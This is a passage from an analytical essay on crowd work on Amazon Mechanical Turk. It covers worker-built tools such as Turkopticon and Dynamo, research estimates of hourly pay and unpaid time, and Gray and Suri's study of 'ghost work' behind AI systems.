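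The remaining defence is that Amazon never intended to offer a full-time job. Full knowledge of the workers' lives would not refute this, because it is a claim about Amazon's intentions, but it doesn't justify much. A shop still pays a Saturday assistant at least the minimum wage, even though nobody could live on one day's work a week. Kauffman adds that marketing for this work targeted single parents, carers and disabled people who faced barriers to ordinary employment. If she is right, its promoters sought out people who were likely to depend on it. She is one worker, and an organiser with a case to make, but her experience shows that some people did depend on it.

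Hiding the workers therefore strengthens two of these defences considerably but does little for the other two, which are that workers are free to leave and that the platform was only ever a sideline. People who accept either of those could still do so after meeting every worker on the site.

### The comparison with other supply chains

A sceptic might ask why any of this is special to crowd work. People do not know who sewed their shirts, and most of what they buy comes from workers they will never see.

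Irani and Silberman partly agree, and describe Mechanical Turk as one link in a supply chain. In their example, a start-up pays someone living at home to translate English phrases into Italian, by the phrase rather than by the hour. The start-up doesn't need to know anything about translation, or that the worker can accept the price because their parents provide food and a room. Investors further up the chain value the start-up partly on how much of the translation it promises to automate.

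Crowd work differs from other work in how much power the buyer has over a worker they know almost nothing about. A requester on Mechanical Turk set the price, judged the result and could keep rejected work without paying for it. These are at least an employer's powers, but the requester knew little more about the worker than a shopper knows about the person who sewed a shirt. The shopper does not set that person's piece rate and cannot keep the shirt without paying for it.

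The workers were also unusually easy to hire. In the interview with Sengul-Jones, Irani says that piecework at home is centuries old, but employers once had to find the workers, carry materials to them and collect the results. DialAmerica, for example, had to hand out its boxes of cards. On Mechanical Turk, someone with a computer and a US bank account could hire pieceworkers in a few clicks and drop them even faster. Many of these new employers were inexperienced, and much of the harm from their mistakes fell on the workers. Dahn Tamir, the large requester who had no time for workers' emails, told Irani that he liked being able to experiment, since a badly written question cost him only "a few bucks".

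The comparison with other supply chains does expose a weakness in Irani's argument. Train passengers don't know who designed the brakes, but nobody thinks this excuses paying the engineers badly. Hiding workers makes their low pay seem acceptable only if people also believe the work is worth little, so the industry's habit of calling the tasks menial may matter more to her conclusion than the interfaces do. Clothing companies hide their workers too, but that does not excuse crowd work, since both industries may deserve the same criticism.

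### Turkopticon

Irani and Silberman also tried to change the platform they were criticising. They began with the "Bill of Rights" survey, which Irani posted in 2008 for a university course on using media for activism. The most common complaint was unfair rejection, raised by 35 of the 67 workers, and 26 wanted faster payment. Fourteen mentioned fair pay in general, eight complained that requesters and Amazon did not respond to their concerns, and seven asked for a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. More workers objected to how requesters used their power than to the pay. The workers disagreed about remedies. Several asked for a union, while several others said without prompting that they did not want one.

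Turkopticon, which grew out of these answers, let workers review requesters. Its name is a joke about the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching them at any moment. Here the workers would watch the requesters. They installed an extension in their web browser, which read the Mechanical Turk page they were viewing, found each requester's ID in the links and put a small button beside the requester's name. Moving the mouse over the button brought up average scores for four qualities:

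- communicativity, or how well the requester responded to workers' concerns
- generosity, or how well the tasks paid for the time they took
- fairness in approving or rejecting work
- promptness in approving work and paying for it

Irani and Silberman kept the scores separate because workers had different priorities. Some needed the money quickly, for example, while others were happy to wait. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped other workers judge whether the review was believable.

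Because a review site is useless without reviews, Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company that later became CrowdFlower, paid workers to write the first 300. The company thought better information would make the market fairer and so help the industry, while Irani and Silberman, the site's founders, wanted to draw attention to exploitation. Christopher Otey later sued CrowdFlower over his pay.

Some requesters wrote flattering reviews of themselves. After two years, Irani and Silberman invited the most prolific reviewers to become moderators. Any user could flag a review, but it disappeared only if a moderator flagged it too. Irani and Silberman decided against letting ordinary users vote reviews down, because a requester could have paid Mechanical Turk workers to vote down the negative ones.

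By 2016 Turkopticon had more than 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. That is an average of about seven reviews per requester, but most probably had far fewer, since a small minority of requesters posted nearly all the tasks. The generosity score was the least reliable because workers in India and the United States had very different ideas of good pay.

Because Turkopticon gave workers information about requesters but gave requesters none about workers' lives, it was more directly relevant to pay than to whether people found unequal treatment acceptable. Researchers later used its ratings in experiments on pay. Its founders had also hoped to start a public argument about working conditions and to see Amazon build its own safeguards. By 2013 Amazon had not done so, and the founders worried that by protecting workers they were helping to keep Mechanical Turk going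 and making it look more legitimate. Irani later put it more harshly, writing that Amazon had co-opted Turkopticon and left it and the workers' forums to deal with the harm the platform did.

### The trouble with publicity

The public argument that followed was not the one Irani and Silberman wanted. Turkopticon appeared in 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015, including one that called it "Union 2.0". Workers who followed the coverage on their forums noticed the same story recurring, in which some technologists had created a digital sweatshop and others had come to the rescue. Irani and Silberman called this the "design savior complex". The articles included little about what workers had built for themselves, such as the forums where they taught newcomers and shared well-paid tasks. One worker had been running a backup copy of Turkopticon for when the main site was slow, and the founders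 did not find out until 2013.

Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation, pointed out that news reports of workers earning $1 or $2 an hour, which were meant to shock readers, also brought new requesters to Mechanical Turk. These readers had learned from the reports that they could get work done at that price, and they offered very little.

This fits poorly with the justification claim. These requesters learned from the articles that there were workers and that they were badly paid, and took the reported pay as the going rate. Milland's account is one forum operator's impression, without figures, but she was well placed to notice. Irani and Silberman argue that the articles did not challenge the idea of menial work, so the low pay still seemed legitimate. If so, publicity about poor pay does not help much unless it also changes what people think the work is worth.

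The founders began refusing to help journalists who would not speak to workers, and when a professor invited them to talk about good practice in an online course, they referred him to workers instead. They turned down a start-up's offer to buy Turkopticon because workers had written the reviews that made it valuable. From 2019, Irani helped turn the project into an advocacy group in which only workers could vote on key decisions.

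### Dynamo and the letters to Jeff Bezos

Reviews helped individual workers avoid bad requesters, but did not help them act together. For *We Are Dynamo*, Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015) spent more than a year talking to over 100 workers about why acting together was so difficult. Many feared that Amazon or requesters would punish organisers, and losing an account meant losing the income from it. Others worried that higher wages would drive requesters away. The forums also had rivalries, which sometimes broke out in what workers called "mega-drama".

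The researchers, who included Milland and another worker, built a site called Dynamo to get round these problems. To prove they were genuine, workers accepted a Mechanical Turk task open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks, and received a single-use code. Dynamo kept no record connecting the code to a worker's ID, and gave each member a random name such as "excited_iguana". Anyone could then propose an idea in 140 characters. An idea became a campaign if it got 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. Workers who wanted the public to see them as people still had to hide from Amazon to organise, much as Rollins's maids had parked their cars out of sight.

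Workers could speak more safely with their identities hidden, but they still found it hard to agree. Campaigns stalled when nobody took the next step, and others often objected when someone did. The researchers found that a trusted person had to keep the campaigns going by setting deadlines and suggesting actions that the group could reverse later. In the first campaign, workers wrote guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk in their research, and 171 workers and 45 requesters had signed them by the time the paper appeared.

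Another campaign addressed workers' invisibility directly. In late 2014 Milland organised letters from workers to Bezos, asking him to present them as skilled and flexible human beings. The workers also wanted to dispel the idea that they were unskilled or only earning "beer money", according to Engadget's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk workers want to be treated like humans* (2014). Amazon had not replied when the article appeared in early December.

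Panteli and colleagues (2019), in *If he just knew who we were*, studied the letters and the campaign's forum posts, and found that workers could feel real commitment to the other parties even though the work was very insecure. The title expresses the hope that Bezos would have treated the workers better if he had known them. He did know that they existed. Mechanical Turk was a "Jeff project" in its early days, and he worked closely with its managers, according to The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*. He may not have known how they lived, which he could have learned from the letters. But the letters went unanswered at the time, so they don't show whether knowing this would have changed how Amazon treated its workers.

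A later Turkopticon campaign came closer to testing this. Its organisers wanted Amazon to limit the damage when a requester rejected an entire batch of work, and suggested counting no more than ten rejections a day against a worker's rating. Under this rule, a new worker with 100 approvals who had 20 tasks rejected in a day would have dropped to 91 per cent instead of 83. In August 2022, for example, a company called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks, rejected the work without explanation and later returned under another name, as Kauffman and Adrienne Williams reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review (2023).

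The organisers gathered a few thousand signatures and took them to Amazon. They brought a worker to their last meeting because her rating had fallen so far after a mass rejection that she could no longer work on the platform. One organiser, Krista Pawlowski, said they wanted Amazon's staff to meet a real person. In her account, which Irani quotes, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records. Amazon's side is missing, but if Pawlowski's account is right, the company left the penalty in place even after its staff had met someone it harmed. This suggests that unfair treatment can continue without being justified, though hiding workers may make it easier to justify.

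## What crowd workers earned per hour (2010 to 2021)

For years, people argued about low pay on Mechanical Turk without knowing how much workers earned per hour. Workers saw a price for each task but not how long it usually took. They might work for several requesters in an hour, none of whom knew about the others, and Amazon did not show workers their hourly earnings.

Researchers estimated hourly pay using experiments, surveys and software that recorded workers' browser activity. Their estimates of typical pay range from under $2 to nearly $7 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. All the figures are historical, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026.

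### The lowest pay workers would accept

Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, looked for the lowest hourly pay that workers would accept, which economists call the reservation wage. On Mechanical Turk, they could easily find this by cutting a worker's pay every few seconds until the worker left, which an employer could hardly do in most jobs.

Workers clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen. After each block of ten clicks, the screen showed what the next block would pay, and the worker could continue or stop. In one experiment the total pay in cents after y blocks was:

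total pay = 10 × (1 − 2^(−y/10))

Workers earned 5 cents in total for ten blocks and 7.5 cents for twenty, and their total pay approached but never reached 10 cents. Suppose a worker took 12 seconds per block and stopped after five. The fifth block paid about half a cent, or $1.52 an hour, and the sixth would have paid $1.42 an hour. The worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, must therefore be between $1.42 and $1.52 an hour.

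Horton and Chilton ran two experiments, with 92 and 198 workers, and estimated a median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour. A reservation wage is the lowest pay a worker would accept, not what the worker earned, and this estimate comes from a job that lasted minutes. The estimate also shifted when the researchers changed the pay, apparently because some workers were aiming to earn a set amount, often a multiple of five cents.

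Workers clearly responded to the price, but not to how long the work took. In one experiment, some workers had to move the mouse six times as far between bars for the same money. If people judge tasks by price and overlook time, a platform that shows only prices may lead them to accept hourly pay they would otherwise refuse.

### What the browser logs recorded

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) analysed a much larger record of ordinary work in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Between September 2014 and January 2017, a browser plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers, recording when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or gave it up. After removing tasks with implausibly short or long times, the researchers calculated that the median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4 per cent of workers averaged more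 than $7.25 an hour.

Working time was hard to measure because workers often accepted several tasks at once, to keep others from taking them, and then did them one at a time. The log doesn't show which of the accepted tasks a worker was doing, so adding up all the durations counts some hours twice. When Hara and colleagues merged overlapping tasks, the median hourly wage rose to $2.11. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work time, it was $1.99.

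The researchers' totals can be used to convert pay per task into effective hourly pay. The 2,666 workers left after data cleaning earned an average of $95.96 each, or about $255,800 in total, and submitted about 3.03 million tasks. The average task paid 8.4 cents and took just under two minutes.

| What the calculation includes | Earnings | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted tasks only | $255,800 | 98,202 | $2.61 |
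| Plus time between tasks, including searching | $255,800 | 102,805 | $2.49 |
| Minus pay for rejected tasks | $254,300 | 102,805 | $2.47 |
| Plus time on abandoned tasks | $254,300 | 148,583 | $1.71 |

Adjusting for rejected work lowers earnings by 0.6 per cent, because requesters rejected 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in recorded. The plug-in recorded the outcome of only about 30 per cent of tasks, so the adjustment assumes that requesters rejected the rest at a similar rate and that rejected tasks offered average pay.

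Rejection therefore cost these workers very little directly, despite the many complaints about it. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have kept the rejection rate low by abandoning tasks they thought a requester might reject. If so, some of the cost of rejection appears in the table as abandoned work.

A better estimate of hourly pay than the $1.71 in the last line of the table is $2.47, because that line counts overlapping hours twice. With overlaps merged, all the tasks that workers accepted, including those they abandoned, took 98,427 hours, and the time between tasks brings the total to 103,030. Hara and colleagues concluded that abandoned tasks reduced hourly pay the most, but the double counting exaggerates their effect. Many of these tasks had probably been sitting in a queue while the worker did something else.

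The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for submitted work and the median requester $4.57, but those who paid less posted far more of the tasks. Workers could not easily identify the better-paying requesters by task price. Higher-priced tasks tended to pay more per hour, with a predicted $2.06 for a one-cent task and $8.84 for a one-dollar task, but price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hourly pay. Workers with better information could plausibly have earned more, and researchers later tested this by experiment.

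### How much of the work was unpaid

Berg, Furrer and colleagues surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and reported the results in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (2018). The workers used Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers or Prolific. They earned an average of $4.43 an hour counting only paid time and $3.31 counting unpaid time as well, according to the Financial Tribune. A 2019 column on the economics site VoxEU gives a range of $2 to $6.50 for average hourly earnings in the ILO's 2017 survey.

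The column also reports 20 minutes of unpaid work "every hour". This almost certainly means 20 minutes on top of each paid hour, or a quarter of all working time, rather than 20 minutes out of every hour worked, or a third, because that would reduce hourly pay from $4.43 to about $3.32. In Bot Populi's *In Search of Flexibility*, microtask workers reported 18.6 paid hours and 6.2 unpaid hours a week, so their unpaid time was also a quarter of the total.

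These figures rely on workers' memories of their hours and earnings. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) measured unpaid time directly. For a week, 100 Mechanical Turk workers used a plug-in that tracked which of the site's pages they had open and whether they were using the mouse or keyboard. They completed 40,903 tasks.

The researchers counted the time workers spent searching for work, watching requesters' profiles, writing to requesters, checking payments, and doing tasks that they gave up or that ran out of time. They left out breaks and reading instructions, because other researchers disagreed about whether these were paid work. They preferred to underestimate unpaid time, partly so that critics could not dismiss them as "exaggerated activists".

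The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid work. Median pay was $3.76 an hour counting only time on tasks, and $2.83 an hour counting unpaid time as well. A worker who earned $3.76 an hour on tasks and was unpaid for a third of their time would have earned about $2.51 an hour overall, less than the reported $2.83. These figures can still be consistent, because the worker with the median pay need not have had the median amount of unpaid time.

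Tasks that expired before the worker could submit them took the most time. This happened to 37 per cent of workers and took a median of 4.5 minutes a day, but the mean was 32 minutes, so some lost far more than others. Those who lost the most time tended to have accepted many tasks at once, which stopped other workers from taking the tasks but sometimes left too little time to finish them.

The unpaid share also varied with experience. Workers who held Amazon's Masters qualification, which gave them access to extra tasks, spent about 20 per cent of their time unpaid, compared with 43 per cent for the others. The Masters workers may have been better at finding work, or the qualification may have spared them some of the search. Only 21 workers held it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

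Most participants overestimated their unpaid time, typically by about 14 per cent compared with the plug-in's record. This small gap suggests that the ILO's self-reported figures are not badly wrong, especially as the plug-in missed some unpaid time.

*TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) used recorded working times to predict a task's hourly pay, which could help workers decide what to accept. But one participant in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), a study of software that workers could use to track their own labour, expected to "get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do".

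### Why CloudResearch's figures were higher

The main evidence for better pay comes from *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research* (2023), by Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues. They disclosed that they all worked at CloudResearch, a company that sells tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk. They used the company's records of more than 26 million completed tasks to calculate that mean pay rose from $5.48 an hour in late 2015 to $6.85 in late 2019. They also asked 2,026 American workers how much people could earn on the platform, and the median answer was $6.48. They called Hara and colleagues' figure of $2 an hour an outlier.

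The $2 figure is the median worker's hourly pay, and Hara and colleagues included each worker's well-paid tasks in that worker's rate. Moss and colleagues' objection that a median hides the occasional well-paid task therefore doesn't apply to it. Their objection is a good argument against using the median task. If someone does nine tasks for $1 and one for $20, the median task pays $1 but the mean is $2.90, which better reflects what the person earned.

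Averaging the hourly rates of individual tasks can also mislead. For example, if a worker earns 20 cents for a one-minute task and 60 cents for a 59-minute task, they have earned 80 cents in an hour. But the tasks' hourly rates are $12 and about 61 cents, which average roughly $6.30.

The way each study averaged pay probably explains much of the disagreement. The mean hourly rate across Hara and colleagues' tasks was $5.66, very close to CloudResearch's figure for late 2015, but dividing the same workers' total earnings by their total hours gives only about $2.47. CloudResearch's description suggests that it also averaged the rates for individual tasks, though the description is not quite conclusive.

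The two datasets also contained different kinds of work. CloudResearch's records came from studies run through its own tools, whereas the plug-in logged whatever its users did, including a huge number of transcription tasks. In Hara and colleagues' data, surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour. A category that was mostly transcription but included photo tagging paid $1.26, while one that included sorting and rating images paid $8.94. So no single figure describes what people earned for the kinds of work AI developers needed.

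Surveys could pay very little too. In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, a researcher admits to paying hundreds of Americans living in poverty about $2 an hour while a graduate student at Harvard. Moss and colleagues suggest that changing norms among academics may have helped raise pay by 2019. Kauffman recalls only "a handful of institutions" adopting fair-pay guidelines.

Pay also differed greatly by country. In Toxtli and colleagues' sample, the 41 workers from the United States earned a median of $11.90 a day, and the 45 from India earned $4. The Americans worked about one and a half times as long, so their hourly pay was perhaps twice as high. CloudResearch's surveys covered only Americans, and Hara and colleagues did not know where their workers lived.

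CloudResearch timed each task from start to finish but left out the time between tasks. The American workers in Toxtli and colleagues' study spent 23 per cent of their time unpaid. Reducing CloudResearch's $6.85 by that share gives about $5.25 an hour, close to the ILO average reported in Gizmodo's *UN Study Finds Average American Crowdworker Earns Less Than $5 an Hour*. About $5 an hour is therefore a reasonable estimate of average American pay in the late 2010s, and $2 to $3 is more plausible for the typical worker worldwide on Mechanical Turk. By either estimate, most crowd workers earned less than the American minimum wage.

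### Whether workers felt mistreated

Workers' opinions of requesters were better than one might expect from their pay. In *The Condition of the Turking Class*, Horton (2010) asked Mechanical Turk workers how honest and fair they thought online employers and employers in their own country were. On average they rated online employers slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Opinions of online employers were also more polarised, with more people holding very positive views. Horton's *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) summarises the result as roughly equal trust in both.

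Moss and colleagues describe Horton's result more favourably, saying it showed that most workers thought requesters were fairer. Their own survey of 2,068 Americans in March 2020 did find a clear difference. On average, workers said that 85 per cent of requesters had treated them honestly and fairly, compared with 74 per cent of employers elsewhere. They reported a median rejection rate of 1 per cent and said that upsetting experiences were rare. The researchers had meant to randomise the order of the two fairness questions, but a programming error put the one about Mechanical Turk first for everyone, which may have affected the answers.

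Moss and colleagues drew random samples from workers at four levels of experience, whereas most surveys on Mechanical Turk go to whoever accepts the task first, which over-represents the most active workers. The results were similar at each level and changed little when the researchers gave more weight to people who did more tasks. But the surveys could not reach people who had left because of bad treatment, and only 11 per cent of the least experienced workers replied to the first survey.

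In the December 2019 survey, 65 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers said they were underpaid, compared with 43 per cent of Americans in a Gallup poll. Yet about 60 per cent were at least somewhat satisfied with what they earned, and 90 per cent were satisfied with the level of stress. Most said they would choose Mechanical Turk over a job in a shop or restaurant at typical pay, including almost three-quarters of those who treated it as full-time work. They particularly valued working from home and choosing their hours.

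The survey also gives a better idea of how many workers needed the money. *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* argued in 2016 that many participants relied on the income for basic needs and were not hobbyists. Moss and colleagues object that its author, Williamson, had interviewed only 49 people, who had chosen to take part. In their sample, 56 per cent called the work paid leisure and 69 per cent spent the money on non-essentials. But 20 per cent used it for essential living costs, and 7.5 per cent, like Kauffman, considered it full-time work.

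The researchers drew this sample from 43,274 recently active people, so the percentages imply that roughly 8,600 Americans used the money for essentials and 3,200 treated the platform as a full-time job. The pocket-money defence was therefore true of most Americans on Mechanical Turk, but not of these workers.

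## Gray and Suri's account of ghost work (2019)

Researchers can measure crowd workers' pay from browser logs and surveys, but they learn little from these about why people do the work or what happens when it goes wrong. Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, noticed this gap when he lectured on crowd platforms. Someone would ask who the workers were, and he would give their sex and average age. Five minutes later the same person would ask again, he recalled at an event covered in Fordham Law News' *Ghosts in the Machine* (2020). Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, proposed that they find out, and they published the results in *Ghost Work* (2019).

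### Five years, two countries and four platforms

Gray and Suri's team spent five years, starting in 2013, studying workers in the United States and India. They conducted more than 200 interviews, watched people work at home, collected tens of thousands of survey responses, and ran dozens of experiments and network analyses. They reached workers by posting paid tasks on the platforms, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *'Ghost Work' in Modi's India* (2019).

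They studied four platforms:

- Mechanical Turk, which set the pattern for later crowd platforms
- the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), a similar platform that Microsoft built for its own use
- LeadGenius, a start-up with social aims, whose workers find sales leads for businesses
- Amara, a non-profit site for translating and captioning videos

The team drew explanations from interviews and used surveys to help check how common they were. Asra, a mother of two in Hyderabad with an engineering degree, said she used Mechanical Turk for "Money, money, money". But she had a housekeeper, and when the researchers pressed her, she said earning her own money made her feel part of something. In the surveys, workers outside the United States were more likely than Americans to put something other than money first. Gray and Suri suggest that Indians who could afford a computer and an internet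 connection were probably fairly secure already. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The team recruited on the platforms, so it probably missed many people who had tried the work and left, though it interviewed some who had lost their jobs. Gray and Suri also worked for the company that ran UHRS. This may have helped them get access, but it is a reason to want independent studies of that platform.

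### The paradox of automation's last mile

Gray and Suri call the gap between what a computer can do and what a person can do the "last mile". Paradoxically, attempts to eliminate human labour keep creating new tasks for people. Engineers automate a job, but the software can't handle every case, so they pay people to label examples and decide the hard cases. As the software improves, this work disappears. Companies then try to automate something more difficult, which creates more temporary work.

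Justin, a stay-at-home father, labelled pictures to help a search engine recognise a "camelback couch", a sofa with a curved back. The software needed at least a few hundred labelled pictures before it could sort new ones. After that, its developers no longer needed Justin to label sofas, but they would want the software to recognise other things.

People can also be part of the finished service. In 2016 Uber introduced a check that compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file. If a driver has shaved off his beard and the software can't match the pictures, a worker may have only seconds to decide whether to let him pick up his passenger. Gray and Suri report that such decisions affected about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. Their example is Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad, but they acknowledge that they never saw her do the task and had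 to imagine the scene. Automation created this task as well as failing to complete it, since a taxi office whose dispatcher knew all the drivers would not have needed the check.

The pattern is much older than AI. In the late nineteenth century, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make shirt decorations too delicate for the mills' machines.

The paradox does not show how much work will remain, what it will pay or who will get it. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, a study of platform workers in Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed a transcriber who has YouTube caption her recordings automatically and then corrects the captions. Jobs that used to take her two or three hours now take 20 to 30 minutes. Correcting captions is last-mile work, but it will provide fewer hours of work than transcribing by hand did unless customers order at least four times as much transcription.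 Another participant said clients were using automated tools instead of hiring people.

Temporary demand gives companies a reason to avoid hiring permanent staff, as it did at Amazon, but it does not give them a reason to hide the workers. The paradox alone therefore does not support the claim that hiding workers lowers their pay.

### Costs that moved to the workers

Conventional employers spend money on recruiting, training and retaining staff. Gray and Suri argue that platforms, which promise to remove these costs, mostly shift them to workers. Joan, who cared for her 81-year-old mother in Houston, had to keep refreshing Mechanical Turk to find new tasks. Justin had never heard of a camelback couch and looked it up in his own time. Kala, an electrical engineering graduate in Bangalore, checked UHRS almost every day but usually couldn't find more than 15 hours of work a week.

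Companies could leave these costs with workers because the platforms let almost anyone join and did not depend on any one person staying. Gray and Suri divide workers into "experimentalists", who try a few tasks and leave, "regulars", who work intermittently, and "always-on" workers, who treat the platform as a full-time job. About 20 per cent of workers do 80 per cent of the tasks, yet the platforms treat all workers as interchangeable.

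Gray and Suri are too optimistic when they write that experienced workers can earn about as much per hour as they would in entry-level service jobs. Joan had years of experience and earned about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. Their own *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019) gives the same figure as Hara and colleagues: only 4 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers earned more than the federal minimum wage. The comparison with service jobs is more accurate for some people in India. Kumuda, who lives in Chennai, made about $350 a month on Mechanical Turk, more than her husband earned as a repairman.

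### When nobody answers

Gray and Suri use the term "algorithmic cruelty" for the thoughtless way software processes people's work. They met workers in both countries who had lost their jobs and their final payments without explanation or a chance to appeal. These workers had nobody to call, whereas a conventional freelancer with an unpaid invoice can usually telephone somebody at the company.

In a national survey that Gray and Suri conducted with the Pew Research Center, 30 per cent of people doing ghost work said they had gone unpaid for some of it. This is compatible with Hara and colleagues' finding that requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of tasks on Mechanical Turk, because the survey counted workers rather than tasks. If every task had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of rejection, about 30 per cent of workers would have had at least one rejection after 60 tasks, so non-payment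 can affect many workers while costing most of them very little.

Losing an account is much more serious, because the worker loses all future income from the platform. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani describes how a software glitch or a change of address could cut workers off without notice. Even when a platform admitted its mistake, it did not compensate workers for the earnings they had lost.

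The word "algorithmic" puts too much blame on software. A program may suspend an account by mistake, but managers decide whether to employ someone to read the appeal.

### What workers did for one another

Gray and Suri found that workers were less solitary than the platforms' designers assumed. Workers shared ways of doing difficult tasks, traded information about requesters and helped one another stay awake while waiting for work. About a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India had joined through a friend. Some also turned to relatives for help. Asra's brother set up her account, and Kala asked her teenage sons whether unfamiliar English phrases were obscene.

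This help also benefited the companies, which got better-trained workers without paying for the training. Gray and Suri found that the regular and always-on workers relied most on one another. According to Almendron's *The hidden global workforce that is still fighting for an eight-hour workday*, those with the strongest networks often got better-paid work. Their contacts may have led them to good tasks, but already successful workers may also have stayed long enough to make more contacts.

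A Mechanical Turk worker quoted in Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world* (2021) compared the competition on the platform to a "fight club".

### From invisibility to poor conditions

Irani had argued that hiding workers makes their treatment easier to excuse. Gray and Suri focus more on how hiding workers stops them and the public from improving that treatment. They link invisibility to poor conditions in four ways, and their observations support some of these links better than others.

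| Connection | What they observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Most people worked alone, though many found others online | Isolated workers struggle to see that others share their problems |
| No common workplace | Workers had no shared site, hours or professional identity | They cannot easily organise or agree on a minimum price, so requesters can push pay down |
| No public pressure | Some people who hired workers knew nothing about them | Consumers who knew about the workers would hold companies to account |
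| No clear legal status | Contractor terms gave workers few protections, and some lost pay with no appeal | The law fails these workers because they fit no existing category |

The lack of a common workplace affects pay most directly. If a hundred people can do a task but cannot agree to refuse less than ten cents, a requester needs only enough people who will accept five. Gray told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that textile workers can at least look around their building and see that others have the same problem. But even if all hundred knew one another, a requester might still find people willing to work for five cents, because some would need the money more than others. Suri later studied requesters' power over pay in separate research with economists.

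The argument about public pressure is much weaker. Gray said in the same interview that no industry had ever so completely sold contract labour as automation. In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), Professor Mark Graham observes that people buying coffee or shoes probably have some idea of a plantation or sweatshop, whereas few can picture the people behind an AI product. But his comparison also shows the limits of public awareness, since people have long known about sweatshops and still buy shoes made in them.

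Gray and Suri also exaggerate the legal gap. They write in their guide that "no laws regulate or guide ghost work", yet in the DialAmerica case an American court had applied ordinary wage law to people doing very similar work at home. Matt Bodie, who reviewed the book for the legal journal Jotwell in 2019, found its history of employment law muddled. He thought Gray and Suri should have started from American wage law's broad definition of employment, which covers anyone whom a business will "suffer or permit to work". Enforcing the law for workers scattered across many countries may be a bigger problem than a lack of law.

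Gray and Suri's definition of ghost work causes a further problem. In the guide, they describe it as labour conditions that overlook or deliberately devalue people's contributions. This has the same flaw as Meluso and colleagues' broader definition of invisible labour, because it includes the poor treatment that hiding the work is supposed to cause. The definition Gray gave in the interview avoids this flaw because it depends only on how companies present the work.

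Gray and Suri also describe people who benefited from being hidden. Lakshya, an engineer in Delhi, was paralysed from the waist down in an accident and was turned down for jobs for at least a year. On UHRS, nobody could see his disability, and he worked almost 200 hours in one month. His experience supports Chiarella's argument that anonymity protects workers from discrimination, though Gray and Suri acknowledge that an ID number can also make requesters forget they are hiring a person.

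### Better platforms and proposed remedies

Gray and Suri thought LeadGenius and Amara were better run than the other two platforms. LeadGenius set a minimum wage and fixed hours, gave workers mentors, and promoted some to permanent jobs. Danelle, who had left a scientific career where she experienced sexism, became its office manager in California. But Lalitha, a mother of two in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion because it required night and weekend shifts.

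Amara let people choose between volunteering and paid work, and encouraged them to work in teams. Carmela, a choreographer, could earn more in less time by promoting products at events, but preferred translating for Amara because she could do it while travelling.

Gray and Suri argue that helping workers collaborate can improve the quality of the work and raise earnings. Their two examples show that a platform can operate this way, but not how much the difference in management mattered. Translating a talk needs different skills from labelling a sofa, and customers might pay more for translation on any platform. Researchers would have to compare similar tasks under different rules to isolate the effect of management. The examples do suggest that platforms can improve conditions without waiting for consumers to notice the workers, since people watching a captioned video rarely know who wrote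 the captions.

Several of the proposed remedies address the imbalance of power. Workers could take their reputation to another platform, so leaving a bad one would not mean starting again. Unions or similar bodies could match people with jobs and handle disputes over pay, and the law could penalise companies that misclassified workers or failed to pay them. Gray and Suri also want a code of good practice and a new legal category of employment that does not assume full-time hours. Bodie complained that they were vague about the new category.

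Other proposals would make workers less dependent on any employer. Gray argued for healthcare, paid leave and education that people could keep as they moved between projects. At a book talk covered by Harvard Law School, she said employees of large technology companies should start by demanding universal healthcare. These benefits would make it easier for workers to refuse bad offers, though a requester might also use them to justify offering less.

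Of the remedies Gray and Suri propose, "truth in advertising" would deal most directly with the hiding of workers from customers, because companies would have to disclose when people were doing the work. Most of the other remedies could help workers even if customers never learned that the workers existed.

### How many people do ghost work?

The book's best-known figure, 20 million people, comes from a 2016 Pew report, which found that about 8 per cent of American adults had earned money from on-demand tasks in the previous year. According to Gray and Suri's guide, these tasks could be "either offline or on", so the figure includes work that customers could see someone doing and is not really a count of ghost workers.

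Gray and Suri cite other American estimates, but these have similar problems. The Economic Policy Institute's range of 1.25 to 2.5 million was based on Uber drivers, and the JPMorgan Chase Institute counted 10.73 million people who had worked through an online platform at least once between 2015 and 2016. A government survey in 2017 covered only people's main jobs, so it missed anyone who labelled pictures as a second job. Gray and Suri admit that no other tally confirms the 20 million.

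Others often left out these caveats when they repeated the number. Microsoft's summary of the book applies the 8 per cent to ghost work. A Kirkus review that Gray and Suri quote on the book's website changed 20 million Americans to 20 million people worldwide, and the New Statesman gave the number without mentioning a country.

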